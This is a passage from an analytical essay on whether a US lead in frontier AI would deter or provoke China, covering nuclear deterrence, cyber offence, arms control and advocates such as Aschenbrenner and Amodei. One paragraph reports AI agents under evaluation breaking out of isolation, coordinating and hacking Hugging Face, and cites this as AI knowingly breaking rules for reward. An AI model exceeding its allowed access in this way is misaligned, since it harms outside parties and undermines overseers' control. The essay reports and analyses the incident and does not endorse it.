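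This is why people worry about what advanced AI could do to the nuclear balance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the fear that it might locate and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would then lose its deterrent, and might lose everything if it held back while the leader moved ahead.

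The political scientist James Fearon thinks that AI is unlikely to do either, as he explains in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Even with brilliant software, it would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as intended. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every step would work would be 37 percent. A real plan would have backups, which would improve the odds. But the attacker could not know by how much, because nobody can rehearse such a strike under realistic conditions, and simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

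The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder. Decoys multiply the objects that sensors must tell apart, perhaps beyond what any computer could handle. Commanders can make some choices by tossing a coin in private, and no AI system can predict the result from the information it has. If missile defences became very good, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Fearon also relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

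Fearon declines to discuss AI with unlimited powers, arguing that no policy makes sense against a threat that can do anything. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is fair against confident claims about the distant future, but it gives no reason to think that AI similar to today's could find every submarine.

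A bigger difficulty is that countermeasures take time. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a successful first strike against a rival's current forces, but he expects the rival to respond, at some cost and possibly some danger. American missile defences already seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. So in Fearon's account, nuclear retaliation remains possible partly because the threatened state arms itself in response.

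This supports a mild version of the spiral model. If decoys cost less than the systems needed to identify them, the race resembles the one in which 50 cents offsets a dollar of the other side's spending, and it should slow once the rival feels safe again. The deterrence model gets less support. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a state with weaker conventional forces can win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it has failed to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. An AI lead would probably be just as hard to turn into concessions on anything China's leaders considered vital.

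Fearon's judgement about the technology seems fairly sound as long as a rival has time to adapt. How governments would react is less certain. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

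### Does AI favour the attacker in cyberspace?

An attacker might also disable nuclear forces by breaking into the computers and communications that control them. Fearon proposes disconnecting those systems from outside networks as far as possible and, where they must use radio, combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. These precautions suit nuclear command, because a state will put up with great inconvenience to protect it, but they are less practical for power grids, banks and military supply systems, many of which have to be connected to be useful.

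In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident also shows that a state with many copies of a capable model could attack on a scale that would once have required a large staff.

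But one successful attack doesn't show that attackers have the advantage. Jervis's question about money requires comparing attack with defense, and we can't tell from the incident how much the same agents could have done to find and repair weaknesses in advance. Hugging Face was also a much easier target than a nuclear command system.

The case for the offence is stronger on Jervis's question about timing. An intrusion that depends on an undiscovered weakness is most valuable before the victim finds and repairs that weakness, so the attacker has a reason to act early. Jervis observed that weapons relying on surprise are almost always offensive. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems.

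Secrecy also makes cyber capability a poor deterrent. A leader cannot easily demonstrate a particular means of attack without helping its rival to block it, and a rival that knows only that the leader has better AI may imagine the worst. A lead in cyber capability therefore seems more likely to frighten a rival than to restrain it, which favours the spiral model. Confidence in this conclusion should be low, because AI may end up helping defenders more than attackers.

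### The dead zone for arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 collection, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but its uses are narrow, so international inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's conventional forces. To check what a state was doing with a large AI model, inspectors would probably need to see the model's algorithms, training data and uses. This would expose commercial secrets, and perhaps military weaknesses that a rival could exploit. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments could accept.

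Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. With small changes, drones that monitor crops could carry out reconnaissance or strikes. Warships once stood out partly because they needed room for a crew. A cargo vessel that steered itself could carry missile launchers and still look like an ordinary cargo vessel.

Vaynman and Volpe do not think military and civilian AI must remain hard to tell apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, observers could easily distinguish them, because both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos in remote areas while their space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable,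 for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it digital watermarks. Miles Brundage, another contributor, doubts that outside observation alone could distinguish military from civilian computing. But he thinks special hardware and careful accounting might reduce "dark compute", computing power whose use nobody has explained, to an acceptable level.

Even a successful cartel would solve only part of the problem, because it would separate military from civilian AI, whereas Jervis was concerned with the difference between attack and defence. A watermark might show that a model helped to run a warship, but not whether the ship was there to protect a coast or blockade one.

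The difficulty of telling offensive AI from defensive AI does not necessarily make a rival more suspicious. Almost any government that could afford better AI would want it, if only for economic reasons, so by Glaser's argument a push for a lead is weak evidence of motive. But the leader also cannot reduce the rival's existing suspicion by choosing a harmless kind of AI, as it might once have done by building fortresses instead of tanks.

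This favours the spiral model between states that already distrust each other. That conclusion is fairly secure for AI models themselves, because the same model can do many things. It is less certain for the weapons that use them, since governments could still agree to make those weapons recognisable.

Frontier AI therefore belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table. In nuclear retaliation, it falls on the right, in the milder world where defence is easier. In cyberspace, it may fall on the left, where attack is easier. Governments may repeat the mistake of 1914 and assume that attack is easier everywhere.

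### Can a rival see the lead?

Strength can restrain a rival only if the rival knows about it. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but the power of an AI model depends on data, code and training methods that companies keep secret. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments with the same evidence might disagree about which was stronger, and could go to war with each expecting to win.

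Computing power is the most visible part of a lead. Factories for advanced chips are so expensive and so few that outsiders can make informed estimates of how many chips a country has. Brundage argues that these estimates are not enough to judge a lead. A company may rent a data centre in another country, so the location of chips does not show who controls them. It also does not show what the chips are used for. And a developer with better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

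A rival that could measure today's AI models perfectly would still be unsure what they meant for war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) distinguishes uncertainty about how powerful AI will become from uncertainty about how armies will use it. In the 1930s, the major powers knew roughly what tanks, aircraft and radar could do, but they did not know how armies would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. The distinction still holds after eight years of progress in AI, because benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do rather than what an army could do with it.

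Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty makes the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous one, because each state knows that a powerful technology is coming but cannot tell how close its rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Because a longer period of this kind leaves more chances for a fatal mistake, Kreps thinks that fast and fairly open progress could be safer than slow and secret progress.

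She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and what might follow. If rivals ran similar simulations and reached similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. But she concedes that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A race strengthens the temptation to be secretive, so fast progress could well be less open. Brundage objects to the speed itself, because developers under pressure cut corners on safety and security.

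Clarity also may not always calm rivals. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their nuclear bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. By the same reasoning, a Chinese government unsure how far behind it was might be less alarmed than one that knew it was far behind. Kreps's argument is stronger where states misread each other's intentions than where they understand each other well and want incompatible things.

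The leader can misjudge the gap as well. On a visit to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard from several people that the United States needed a larger lead before it could slow down. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, but people kept describing China as catching up or winning. Jervis distinguished between how threatened leaders feel and how much safety they demand, and noted that those who demand a great deal react to even minimal threats. If Americans cannot say what lead would be enough, Chinese leaders have little reason to expect the United States to stop seeking a larger one at any particular point.

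Low visibility weakens the deterrence model, because a rival must recognise a state's strength to be deterred by it. This judgement deserves moderate confidence. Low visibility gives less support to the spiral model, because a rival that cannot measure a lead may underestimate it and feel no fear. How much support it gives depends on whether Chinese leaders tend to overestimate or underestimate American AI, which cannot be determined from the technology.

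### How large is the lead, and will it last?

Most of the 2026 estimates put Chinese models roughly half a year behind American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says two to three months, but it deserves less weight because it does not explain how its author reached that figure.

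Reports also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing it. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying. Over a longer period, the gap looks stable. 80,000 Hours notes that many people concluded China had caught up in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Almost two years later, Chinese models were still about six months behind.

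The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours, yet the two countries' models are close in capability. This suggests that the leader's advances in AI spread to its rivals.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and meets less wind. They can train models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also buy similar training material, read published research, smuggle chips and steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Following the United States closely therefore shortens the American lead by about seven months, or half.

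tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability in a similar way, into what China produces from its own chips, talent and data and what it derives from the United States. The division matters because the second part depends on what American companies do. If they slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might shrink less than a simple comparison of speeds implies. Conversely, an American sprint would give them more to copy.

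Most of the leading Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models, so other countries, including the United States, soon have access to whatever those companies achieve. This limits how long any state can keep a capability to itself once a Chinese developer has reproduced it.

A lead in AI could compound because developers use AI in AI research. A better model helps its developers build the next one sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible in how much AI engineers rely on AI coding agents. If the process became fast enough, one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

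Measuring a lead in months can hide this process. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every four months. A state that is six and a half months ahead then has about three times its rival's capability. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would give it more than nine times its rival's capability. The follower would still reach each level six and a half months after the leader, but it would be much weaker relative to the leader at any given moment.

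The leader may not pull away, because the follower's researchers also use AI and can copy improvements that the leader's AI discovers. The gap in months widens only if the leader's research speeds up by more than the follower's research and copying combined. The American advantage in chips makes that possible, especially if automated research needs a lot of computing power. Better espionage or distillation would instead help the follower keep up. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger.

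A state with a good model also needs time to turn it into a stronger army. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take over a year to certify a supplier and its model. If so, a Chinese developer could match a model before American forces could use it. Vaynman and Volpe likewise expect major powers to reach important milestones so close together that no state will have time to exploit being first.

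The present lead is therefore persistent but not commanding. China has not closed the gap, but it doesn't have to wait long for any particular capability. Such a lead does little to support the claim that a rival will give up, because following has worked well and costs less than leading. It does not support the strongest form of the spiral model either, since a state that expects to match its rival within months has less reason to panic. China's most natural response is to keep following and to build enough chips at home to continue if the United States cuts off access.

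The estimates of the current gap are good enough to support that judgement for 2026, though 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk may rely on some of the same test data. The estimates are a poor basis for predicting what happens if AI takes over most AI research. A government that expected this might treat a six-month lead as the start of a permanent one, and would then have far more reason either to fear the leader or to conclude that resistance was hopeless.

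## Why might a commanding AI lead restrain rivals?

Most people who want the United States to build a commanding lead in AI expect China to respond roughly as the deterrence model predicts. They think that if the lead is large enough, China will see a challenge as pointless. They rarely mention Jervis, and they disagree about what the lead is for. Some want it mainly to gain time to make AI safe, while others want it as the basis for a settlement with China.

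### The advocates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out one of the fullest versions of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to take over AI research and soon afterwards produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the military effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons a few decades more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost few soldiers. If superintelligence produces decades of military progress in a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive.

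Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety. A developer two months ahead of its rival would lose its lead if it spent six months checking that it could control a new model, whereas one with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead. He doubts that a treaty could hold while the race is close, because either side could break it and pull away before the other could respond. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its internal affairs.

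Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related "entente strategy" the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off taking the same bargain than continuing to compete. In an essay on export controls a few months later, Amodei wrote that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

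In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that a lead would also give American AI companies time to slow down. He now wanted AI companies to do so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he would not let American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, because China could then pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies". Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. To protect the lead, Amodei would refuse to sell China AI chips or the machines that make them, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and tighten security at AI companies. In May, Anthropic had called for a lead of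 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it thought would also help it to engage Chinese experts on safety.

Amodei also wants to negotiate. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, his essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still combines safety talks with export controls and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

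The US government's aim is simpler. An executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain and enhance American global dominance in AI. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that a congressional commission had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner and Amodei say much more about what China would do after losing.

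Much of the official argument is about the danger of coming second. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Even if he is right, that does not show that an American lead would restrain China, because equality would also prevent Chinese domination. Advocates of a lead can reply that equality would not last if AI accelerated AI research. This is a good reason to want some margin, but it depends on how much AI would speed up that research.

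### From a lead to restraint

The argument that an American lead would restrain China has five steps, which don't all support the same kind of restraint. China might refrain from attacking, for example, but stay in the race and reject American terms.

| Step | What must be true | Restraint it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The lead becomes usable power | The leader can control its AI and put it to military or economic use before the rival has something similar | All three kinds, since the other steps depend on it |
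| The rival sees the lead | Its leaders believe that the lead exists and that it matters | All three kinds |
| The rival judges a challenge hopeless | It expects an attack to fail, or it expects never to catch up | Refraining from attack in the first case, giving up the race in the second |
| The rival expects tolerable treatment if it yields | It believes the leader will keep its promises when nobody can punish it for breaking them | Giving up the race and accepting terms |
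| The rival has no better option | Yielding is better than following, copying or relying on other weapons | Mainly accepting terms |

An argument with five steps can be weak even when each step is plausible. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, all five would be true about one time in three. The first three, which matter most for preventing an attack, would all be true about half the time.

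### Power and control

A lead on tests of AI models does not automatically make a state stronger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, complains that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Like Fearon, he points out that software alone does not produce drones, and he adds that China might use AI in more factories and vehicles even if an American model solved harder mathematics problems. Bauschard argues that a lead would have to create a specific gap to count, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side could neither detect nor recover from.

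Amodei has some evidence for such a gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown AI to be a tool of national strategic importance. But 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model to match Mythos within months, which would leave an American government little time to turn the advantage into anything lasting.

The leader must also be able to control its AI. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. Shultz similarly objects to Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks, noting that OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models.

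Aschenbrenner and Amodei would answer that this is why they want a lead, which would give the leader time to solve the problem of control. I think this is their best argument, but the leader can't use the same months for both safety and deterrence. If the United States is 24 months ahead and uses 18 of them to make its models safe, it has a six-month lead left to deter China. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if export controls slowed China by more than caution slowed the United States, but it would need a larger lead than either safety or deterrence alone required.

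### Would Chinese leaders be impressed?

The rival must also believe that the lead matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, or in AI that rapidly improves itself. On this account, their strategy is "fast follow". They expect to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking, and until then will accept models one or two years behind American ones. They hope to compensate by putting AI into robots, drones and missile systems sooner than the United States does.

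If this is right, China's strategy already allows for the lead that Anthropic hopes for. A gap of 12 to 24 months would not make Chinese leaders despair, because they would not think they had lost anything decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. An American demonstration of overwhelming capability might persuade Chinese leaders, but it would also give them a reason to abandon "fast follow" for something more urgent. The evidence about what Chinese leaders believe is thin, and models like Mythos may have changed their minds.

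### When is a challenge hopeless?

The argument that a commanding AI lead restrains rivals is strongest for military attacks, because Chinese leaders could rule out an attack without believing that the United States had won the AI race for good. The main exception is a rival that expects waiting to be worse than fighting, which might consider sabotage or a preventive attack.

It is much harder to make catching up look hopeless. Chips offer advocates the most promising way to do it. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, chiefly because it could not make enough AI chips. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cited an estimate of the computing capacity of chips made by Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, which put it at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two percent in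 2027.

Anthropic says China is close to the frontier because of distillation and companies that evade export controls. But ChinaTalk estimates that stopping that kind of copying would extend the lead to only 13 or 14 months, around the lower end of Anthropic's range. Reaching 24 months would take more, such as tighter limits on chips or much faster American research. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

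A rival may also have reason to keep competing despite a long gap. If China expected to match every American capability two years later, it would still get two-year-old AI for its factories, hospitals and army. It would have a reason to stop only if it expected the gap to keep growing, or if the United States could use those two years to prevent it from ever catching up. Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese research organisation, takes the opposite view from the advocates, vowing in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* that China will "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". His statement is weak evidence of what China would do, because it is easy to be defiant in public.

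### Promises from a state that nobody can challenge

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect China to accept a bargain if it concludes that it cannot win, but China would have to trust the United States to honour that bargain later. A state that is gaining power cannot commit itself to refrain from using that power in future, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Even if American leaders made the offer sincerely, they might be unable to bind their successors.

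Some invented numbers show why a larger lead might not help. Suppose Chinese leaders value their position at 60 if they yield and the United States keeps its promises, −40 if they yield and it breaks them, and 10 if they go on competing. If r is the probability that the United States keeps its promises, they should yield when

60r − 40(1 − r) > 10

which means that r must be above 0.5. Now suppose the American lead grows, so that competing is worth −10 instead of 10. If nothing else changes, r needs to be only 0.3, as the advocates would hope. But the United States could also do more harm to a China that had yielded. If a broken promise is now worth −90 to China, r must be above 0.53. China needs more trust than before, even though competing has become less attractive, and it has less reason for trust because the United States would lose less by breaking its word.

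The advocates also differ on what they would promise. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference addresses the Chinese leaders' likely fear for their own survival. Amodei's 2024 bargain is harder for those leaders to accept, because countries receive the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting a coalition that promotes democracy. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year its Soviet counterpart lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. Amodei's 2026 proposals concentrate on safety and ask less of China politically. Even so, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called them an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

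The leader could make its promise to share the benefits more believable by handing some over early. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might also let countries make binding commitments. This would be important if it worked, but nobody has shown how a weaker state could verify that a stronger state's AI would enforce an agreement against its own makers.

China's nuclear weapons are a more familiar guarantee that the United States would keep its promise of non-interference. If Fearon is right that they would survive an American lead, the United States could not safely do whatever it liked to China, so China could more easily believe the promise. But China would also have less need to accept American terms. The advocates therefore face a trade-off. A lead that more completely defeats China's means of resistance also gives China less reason to trust what the United States offers in return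 for giving them up.

### Does pursuing AI show that China is expansionist?

Promises matter less if China is the unafraid, expansionist rival that the deterrence model describes, because such a rival needs only to see that expansion would fail. American politicians often describe China this way. In June 2026, officials cast it as the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026).

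China's pursuit of AI is poor evidence that it is expansionist, and Glaser's argument about an American push for a lead explains why. Suppose an expansionist China would pursue advanced AI with probability 0.95 and a security-seeking China with probability 0.90. An observer who thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of an expansionist China only from 50 to 51 percent after seeing China pursue it. Brookings notes that China's national programmes aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. Its military and security agencies also want AI, for both defence and attack. A large state of either kind would probably want AI for much the same purposes.

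Amodei can make his case without claiming to know China's motives. Since intentions may change, he could argue that democracies should not depend on the goodwill of an authoritarian government with overwhelming power. I find this persuasive as a reason not to fall far behind. But the spiral model attributes the same reasoning to states seeking security, and Chinese leaders can apply it to the United States. If Americans would feel unsafe under Chinese superiority whatever Beijing promised, Chinese leaders may feel the same about American superiority.

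Better evidence of expansionist aims would have to come from China's conduct outside AI, such as its treatment of its neighbours. Shultz cites reports that the Chinese government uses AI for censorship and predictive policing. The reports give people in China good reason to fear their government's use of AI, but repression at home doesn't show that a government intends to conquer other countries.

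### The reply that China would do it anyway

Advocates often reply to critics that China will pursue AI whatever the United States does. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit. If this is true, China would have an AI programme even without an American lead, so the lead cannot be blamed for it.

If nothing the United States does affects China's pursuit of AI, as the reply claims, then a commanding lead won't make China give up. Advocates of the lead can still argue that it would deter an attack, or that the United States needs it for protection. But to argue that it would end the race, they have to say that China's effort responds to American strength, and then China might also respond by increasing its effort.

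China can pursue AI with more or less effort. A government can encourage companies to build useful AI without mobilising the country to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a mobilisation, and Astral Codex Ten's account of "fast follow" is consistent with that judgment. Even if China was certain to pursue AI of some kind, an American push could still determine how hard it tried.

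American decisions also affect how fast China can go. ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies could slow down. If they limited their computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each further advance requires several times more computing power, so giving up even a large share would set them back less than one might expect. If they kept building at full speed but held new models back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The real gap might not shrink and could even widen. This is only one analyst's estimate, but it weakens the claim that any American caution would help China.

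The deterrence argument concludes that China has no better option than to yield. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that casts doubt on Amodei's plan to remove China's other options by cutting its chip supply. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it, as Amodei fears. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. The model also leaves less room for agreement when the winner's prize is larger. American officials who say that winning AI means winning everything may therefore be giving China another reason to compete.

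Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, keeps the coercive part of the argument but drops the demand for permanent superiority. He thinks China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China accepts limits on both countries. China would then have something to gain by agreeing, and it would not have to trust a United States whose power it could no longer check. The United States would have to accept that its advantage might be temporary, an outcome that Aschenbrenner's plan and the policy of dominance are meant to prevent.

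## Why might a commanding AI lead provoke rivals?

People who expect a commanding American lead to provoke China usually say that it would look threatening, which can mean two things. Chinese leaders might take the push for a lead as evidence that the United States means them harm. This is the spiral model proper, and the United States could in principle interrupt it by showing that its aims are peaceful. Chinese leaders might also think well of current American intentions but fear what a later government could do once nobody could stop it. Evidence of good intentions does little to ease that fear, because the fear is about power the United States does not have yet and leaders who may not be in office yet.

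Most writers on AI don't distinguish between the two fears. They also disagree about whether a frightened rival would race in earnest, steal the leader's models, or attack the leader's data centres.

### Fear of American intentions

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) writes that American officials grew wary as China's economy and armed forces expanded and Beijing invested heavily in high technology. The United States then tightened export controls, screened foreign investment more strictly and restricted trade with several Chinese firms, citing national security. Many in China saw these measures as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. Washington's official talk of "winning the AI race" supported that interpretation.

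Xiao expects this to deepen mistrust, intensify competition and leave less room for talks on safety, but does not predict an attack. Xiao proposes correspondingly mild remedies. Both governments should stop describing the contest as zero-sum or existential. Each should also specify the areas where national security rules out cooperation, and then stop adding to them. As an encouraging precedent, Xiao cites the understanding between Presidents Xi and Biden that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

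Almost every grievance Xiao lists is something the United States did to China, so a lead that American companies won without export controls might cause less resentment. Advocates of a commanding lead, though, consider the controls essential. Xiao's account is also fairly weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, since a scholar at a Chinese university would probably describe China as defensive whether it was or not.

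Rendall and colleagues put more of the blame on American rhetoric. They think that only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that whatever China is doing now, it might feel compelled to join such a race if the story took hold. They suggest that some Americans who tell the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and a commercial interest in how the government responds. If Chinese leaders conclude that the fear behind an American push is a pretext, they have more reason to see the push as hostile.

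Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already applied this reasoning to the leader's own choice. Their paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) represents their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

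How far this weakens the case for racing depends on how strongly the rival reacts. Suppose it races with probability a if the leader races and with probability b if the leader holds back. Racing is then worth 4 − 2a to the leader and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so restraint is better when

2a − 3b > 1

If a is 0.9, restraint is better for America only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese race from 90 percent to below about 27 percent (b < 0.27), which is a large reduction to expect. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that a race would be much worse for both countries than its advocates admit, since it would raise the risks of war and of losing control of AI. If a race is worth 1 to each country instead of 2, restraint is better whenever b is below about 0.57. They warn against putting much weight on the particular payoffs, and the values of a and b here are invented. The calculation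 still shows that the two sides disagree about how bad a race would be and how much China's effort depends on America's.

### Fear of American power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept two of its advocates' assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know this. They also assume that governments care above all about their country's survival. A Chinese government that fit these assumptions would regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, because the project might destroy the value of its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman also mention American aims, citing Amodei's hopes for military superiority as a reason for Chinese alarm, but their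 argument doesn't depend on those aims.

China could respond by stealing the results, in which case the United States would have paid for a lead and then lost it. If American security were good enough to prevent theft, China would have reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to remove the American lead without starting an all-out war. They cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, though war games are better evidence of what players find plausible than of what governments would do.

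They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress, but its use of energy and chips and the activities of its researchers would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

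The first of these rejections is too quick. Americans might want a lead because they think a decisive advantage is possible, while Chinese leaders consider it too unlikely to justify a war. The United States might also want superintelligence for reasons unrelated to a Chinese project. And if a state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons despite a rival's AI lead, as Fearon expects, one of the two assumptions behind both the race and the danger is false. Katzke and Futerman could accept this, since they argue only that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should also believe in the danger. Their argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who believes in a decisive advantage. As Rendall and colleagues point out, his plan seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war.

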